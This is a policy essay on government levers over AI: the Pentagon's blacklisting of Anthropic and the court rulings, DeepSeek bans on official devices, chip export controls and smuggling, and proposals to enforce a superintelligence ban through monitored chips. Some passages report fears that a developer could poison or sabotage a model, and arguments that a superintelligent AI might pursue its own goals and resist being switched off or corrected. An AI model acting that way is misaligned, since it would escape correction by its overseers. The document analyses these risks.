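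Hegseth's order put far more at risk, because many large companies sell something to the military. A cloud provider or bank with one Pentagon contract would have had to stop using Claude even for work unrelated to defense. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the potential loss was 30 times the most Anthropic could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year.

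Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. McNamee reported in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that defense suppliers were also moving away from Claude.

Anthropic's losses are unclear. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions in business. Anthropic has an incentive to claim a large figure, and nobody outside the company has verified it. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that her March injunction had suspended the measures, so the small losses did not show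 that the measures were harmless.

### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In the California case, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions concerned threats from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. The law also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

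The government's account of the danger had changed during the case. In early March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model after handing it over, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, which are also "black boxes", and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

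Challenges under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic did worse. In April, during the war with Iran, the judges refused to suspend the designation. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having the court manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime.

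On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

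The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. In practice, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. A week after Lin's ruling, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) quoted Michael as saying that the designation still applied to the department and its suppliers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

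### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to Michael, about 90% of the classified work that had used Claude had moved to other models by September 10. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and is hardly a neutral judge.

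The move took about seven months because the Pentagon depended on Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the military was using Claude in operations against Iran days after Trump's order. The model was part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helps commanders choose targets. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake was relying on a single model, whichever company supplied it. A buyer with several suppliers can impose conditions much more easily because it loses little when one of them refuses.

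Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the company's Mythos model. One official told Vincent that a private Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's AI platform rather than the choice of model, but such a difference in speed may tempt staff to do official work on private accounts that the department can't check.

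Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon kept its own terms and found suppliers it considered acceptable. Most bans fail if the activity they target moves elsewhere, but a buyer that switches suppliers gets what it wanted. The result is less comforting for anyone worried about autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's refusal kept only its own models out of uses it considered unsafe, and the Pentagon can look for another model to do the same work. How much protection remains depends on the terms that rivals accepted. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had announced "safety theater."

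### DeepSeek on government devices

Most governments that barred DeepSeek from official devices acted within about two weeks in early 2025. They objected that the Chinese company stores users' data in China, where the authorities could demand access to it.

| Place | When | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | January 31 to February 3 | government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure |
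| Texas | January 31 | devices issued by the state |
| Australia | February 4 | federal government systems and devices, but not corporate bodies such as the postal service |
| South Korea | from February 5 | work computers at individual ministries, including defense and trade |
| New York and Virginia | February 10 and 11 | state government devices and networks |

These bans cover only the government's own use. An Australian official can still open DeepSeek on a personal phone, and private companies can still use it. The bans are easy to enforce because an employer controls its own computers and network, so it can block websites and see which apps staff have installed. The chance of detecting a violation on a managed laptop is probably close to 100%, far higher than under a nationwide ban such as Italy's.

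Governments bought very little from DeepSeek, so banning it from official devices gave the company almost no reason to change. The bans also set no conditions that DeepSeek could meet to get them lifted, unlike the South Korean regulator's suspension of downloads. They were meant to keep official data away from the company, which they can do even if it changes nothing.

There appear to be no published figures on how many officials used DeepSeek before or after governments banned it on work devices. Those who stopped could switch to ChatGPT or another approved chatbot, as the governments wanted. The remaining risk is that staff paste official documents into DeepSeek on their own phones, which the bans can't prevent.

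A government can also run DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers without sending the company any data. Microsoft has done this. Its president, Brad Smith, told US senators in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, while Microsoft's cloud service was offering a DeepSeek model on its own computers. Governments worried about hidden flaws or censorship in the model itself would need to ban the model as well as the app.

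### A light lever or a punishment

Purchasing conditions are often lighter than fines or bans, and easier to undo. The White House's neutrality rules expire on their own, and the GSA rewrote its clause within about three months without needing a vote in Congress. A supplier that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, and the government can return to that supplier later. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If Hegseth had accepted, Anthropic would have lost a contract whose annual value was about one day of its revenue, and the Pentagon would have got the terms it wanted from someone else.

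The objection is that a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with a supplier it has fallen out with. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. The government normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it from contracts, but the supply chain laws let the Pentagon skip those steps.

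The government replies that it was protecting military operations and wants no company to have a veto over lawful uses of a weapon or an intelligence system. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits, which could be dangerous in combat. The government also says it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private, and that it kept negotiating after the company's public criticism. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

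This is a good argument for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It also supports some limits on contractors, because Palantir or another contractor could otherwise build a rejected model into a system for the Pentagon. It does not explain why a military caterer should have to stop using Claude to plan menus, since that would not put the model into a Pentagon system.

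The fear of sabotage is also less justified than it first appears, because a company planning to sabotage the military would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic instead refused openly, which told the Pentagon exactly which uses to keep away from its model. Katsas's worry is still reasonable in general, since nobody can yet fully check a large model for hidden behavior.

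The bans on DeepSeek suggest a workable boundary. A government can decide what runs on its own systems, and on those its contractors build for it, without giving much of a reason. If it also restricts what contractors do in their other business, it is using the contract to regulate the wider market, and it should have to show evidence and give the company a hearing, as it would with a fine.

Without such a boundary, the threat affects suppliers before any official carries it out. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from the Pentagon and $1 billion from companies that also sell to the Pentagon. If refusing a condition means losing the contract and running a 2% risk of losing the other customers too, the refusal costs an average of $30 million a year instead of $10 million. Some developers would accept terms they consider unsafe. Others would avoid selling to the military, leaving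 the Pentagon with the suppliers least inclined to object.

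## US chip export controls: from a ban to a charge per sale

The terms of a government contract bind only companies that want the contract, but export controls let the United States decide which foreign customers a company may supply. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling their best AI chips to China. Since August 2025 it has allowed some sales in return for a share of the price.

The main company affected is Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Before the controls, about a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue came from China. Its customers there included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which wanted the chips to train and run their own AI models.

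### Why chips are easier to control than software

A frontier developer trains a model on tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and needs more chips to run the finished model for users. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2023 and cost around $30,000. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s 30 days would take 10,000 of them about 300 days, and competitors may have released something better by then. A developer with too few chips has to wait, train smaller models or run fewer experiments.

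Italy's order against DeepSeek could not stop Italians from using its models, because anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few companies therefore form a chokepoint for the whole industry. Large numbers of chips also need data centers, which draw a lot of power and are hard to hide.

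US policy now reflects this difference. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that covered chips and some model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 2026 rule formally removed most of the system, including the category for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the chip controls.

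### From a ban to a 25% charge

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licenses to sell its best chips, such as the A100 and H100, to China, and rarely grants them |
| October 2023 | It extends the controls to slower versions that Nvidia had designed for China |
| April 2025 | It adds the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| August 2025 | President Trump allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
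| December 2025 | He announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 for a 25% charge |
| January 2026 | The US starts to review H200 license applications individually |
| August 2026 | China admits its first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops H200 shipments, and the US restricts foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

The 15% share raised almost nothing. Nvidia told investors that the US government had not written it into any regulation, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

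By the US government's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The charge on H200 sales has a firmer legal basis than the charge on H20 sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The government also approves each buyer, sets security conditions and caps sales to China at half the volume that goes to US customers. It approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

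The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

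Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

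The size of that stockpile was reported by two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere or at another time, or the reported stockpile may be too large.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China but gave no reason. Nvidia has since announced that it has reinstated its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, but there appear to be no reports that shipments have resumed. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion would have brought the US government about $600 million.

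### How many chips smugglers moved

Nobody keeps records of smuggled chips, so every estimate extrapolates from news reports, online listings and court cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. CNAS researchers Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

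They multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses this part of their model, gives ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Intermediate values, such as 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per vendor, where the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom.

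As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but sellers may exaggerate, and two brokers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, added a second method based on public allegations about chips that went missing or left legitimate supply chains. The alleged chips totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. For example, if half of the alleged chips reached China and the allegations cover a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 600,000.

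This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the vendor method gave 700,000. Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Estimate | Year covered | Median number of chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
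| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

These estimates agree partly because they share a method. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from Grunewald and Fist's figure. Epoch AI's allegations are more independent, but two cases account for about 90% of them. One is a federal prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The other is a Bloomberg report on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centers. If those chips turn out to be somewhere legal, Epoch AI's total will fall considerably.

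In March 2026, prosecutors in the Super Micro case charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). On October 1, the FBI arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, 2026, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*). Singapore has arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Illegal exports seem to have continued after the US relaxed its rules (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

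*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven defendants in the four US cases, two of whom have pleaded guilty. The $974 million is less than the Super Micro allegation alone, probably because it includes only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China in the spring of 2025. In each case, a front company bought the hardware legally, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. Some smugglers relabeled the goods, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

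Penalties for smuggling chips can be large, but whether they deter it depends on how often the authorities catch smugglers and collect the money. Grunewald and Fist think several cases from 2024 could each have drawn a penalty of more than $200 million. If a broker made $24 million on a $120 million order and faced a one in four chance of paying a $200 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $50 million, about twice the profit. If the chance were one in twenty, the expected penalty would be $10 million, less than half the profit.

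The real chance is probably closer to the lower figure. In 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Also, many sellers are in China, where reselling the chips is legal.

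### What the ban achieved

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips equals about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. That share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the controls, China was buying a fifth or more of what Nvidia sold to data centers. The ban may therefore have cut China's share by half or more even with smuggling, although Chinese companies might not have kept pace with the American spending boom anyway.

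The evidence on delays comes largely from Chinese developers. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, points out that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that DeepSeek's chief executive called the controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress. A Chinese executive has some reason to exaggerate the harm to get the controls lifted. But Chinese developers have also acted as if they needed American chips. Of 22 notable models that Grunewald and Fist counted as purely Chinese, developers trained only two on Chinese chips.

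In 2024, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, so the same money would buy about a third as much computing. US enforcement explains only part of the increase, because demand for AI had surged and Beijing was also blocking legal imports.

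The ban did not keep the best chips away from China's leading developers. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The ban does seem to have made computing scarcer and more expensive for these companies.

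### Where the demand went

Some of that training may have taken place outside China. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and send its data over the internet, so the chips never enter China. This was generally legal until November 2026, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude it.

The November rule is meant to stop remote computing from circumventing the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is small for frontier training. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires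 licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The route was probably much larger than the licensed trade. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Licensed H200 sales at their autumn pace would have totaled less than $10 billion a year. Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips, so it may lose little. But another gap may remain inside the United States, where buying a chip requires no export license. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS investigation found Chinese-owned US companies leasing or reselling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

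People disagree more about whether the ban also built up China's own chip industry. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", and Nvidia has long argued that the controls hand its customers to Huawei. Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips years before 2022 and lacks the machines to make enough good ones. The Center for AI Safety puts Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated annual Chinese demand of 1.8 million H20s. These figures probably date from 2025, and output has likely grown since.

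Events in 2026 fit neither account neatly. When the US reopened sales, Beijing refused most of the chips, which suggests that lifting a ban does not by itself restore the old market. Chinese officials may have learned from the controls that Washington could cut off supply at any time. But Beijing let companies import some H200s for training, so Chinese chips apparently could not yet replace them for that use.

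Scarcity also pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, and its engineers wrote low-level code to work around the slow connections between chips. Critics of the controls cite this as proof that they backfired, but American developers also want to train cheaply, and they could adopt the methods that DeepSeek published while keeping the advantage of having more chips.

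### A price for risk or a source of revenue

In economic theory, the best charge on a sale equals the harm expected from it. Suppose selling China 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each raised the chance of a $1 trillion loss, perhaps in a war over Taiwan, by half a percentage point. The expected harm would be $5 billion, or $50,000 per chip. A charge that large would exceed the chip's price and probably end the trade. If the chance rose by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected harm would be $5,000 per chip, and a 25% charge, or $7,500, would more than cover it.

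Neither the 15% nor the 25% rate appears to be based on a public estimate of harm. The rate rose by only ten percentage points for a chip with more than six times the processing power. It is also the same for every approved buyer, although a chip used to recommend videos poses less risk than one that a military laboratory can use. A buyer willing to pay three times the old price on the unofficial market will hardly buy less because of a 25% charge.

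The buyer list and the volume cap do more for security than the charge because they limit who gets the chips and how many. The harm may rise steeply once a rival has enough chips, and Weitzman's result favors a fixed quantity in that situation. But the government has not always applied its safeguards carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

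Neither side's position on chip sales gives a good reason for the charge. If Huang is right that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, the sales improve US security and a charge only discourages them. His opponents argue that the chips could help China win a war or build dangerous AI first, and $600 million a quarter would be poor compensation for that. Charging for the risk makes sense only if the harm is real but modest and someone has estimated it. Otherwise the charge mainly raises revenue and makes the sales easier to defend politically.

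### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some researchers and campaigners want to use chips to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

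Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry that a system more capable than people might pursue goals of its own, and that nobody could then switch it off or correct it. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give developers no reliable way to choose such a system's goals. If they are right, there could be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

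Fines and damages work badly against human extinction, because there would be no court left to impose them and no victim to compensate. Governments can still penalize developers for breaking safety rules before anything goes wrong, and mandatory insurance could make developers convince an insurer first. These measures would be enough if some achievable level of precaution made the risk acceptable. Supporters of a ban believe nobody yet knows what those precautions are.

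They also argue that a general ban would let developers who want to slow down do so without losing their position to rivals. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the most dangerous system still gets built.

### How chips would enforce it

A superintelligence would be software, which a government could not find or recall once copies had spread. Most proposals therefore target the computing power needed to train one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Owners would have to keep any group of chips stronger than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations,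 so smaller groups are unlikely to exceed the limit.

Enforcement would start at the factories, where TSMC and a few other manufacturers would report every advanced chip. Governments would record who owns each chip and where it is, and inspectors would visit the data centers to count the chips and check how they were being used. Grunewald and Fist recommend software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. For example, a trusted computer could send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometers away.

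Smuggling under the export controls is a warning for such plans. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, enough to fill more than six data centers of 100,000 chips each. But the export controls try to keep chips from a country that wants them and does not punish people for reselling them. If China had joined an agreement, its own police and officials would enforce the limit. Smuggling would still be profitable if someone wanted to train in secret, but smugglers would have far fewer places to sell.

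### The main objections

Better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, so any fixed limit on computing gets weaker each year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^24 in a little over four years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually cover ordinary scientific computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Such research takes only a few people with modest computers, so it is much harder to police than data centers, and forbidding it would limit what scientists can study and publish.

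A ban that only some countries observed could make matters worse. If the United States and its allies stopped, developers in China or elsewhere might build the banned systems first, perhaps with less care. Supporters of a ban mostly agree, which is why they want an international agreement that includes both the United States and China. The two governments would have to trust each other's inspectors in their most valuable data centers while competing over chips. Arms control agreements have achieved similar inspections for nuclear weapons, but countries did not give up any commercial use by limiting their missiles.

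Stopping could also lead to deaths, because a superintelligent system might find cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. If a pause delayed a treatment that would save 2 million people a year, each year of delay would mean 2 million more deaths. Whether a pause is still worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Even a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and by this arithmetic a one-year pause would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. People who consider extinction far less likely than 1%, or who doubt that waiting would teach anyone how to avoid it, conclude that a pause is not worth it.

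The boundary is also hard to draw, because nobody can say in advance which model will turn out to be superintelligent. Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it forbids many harmless models, and a limit on abilities applies only after someone has built and tested the system. Critics also fear that a worldwide chip register would give a few governments control over who may use advanced computing, and that those governments would be slow to give it up. The Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting the ban do not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or how to measure public support.
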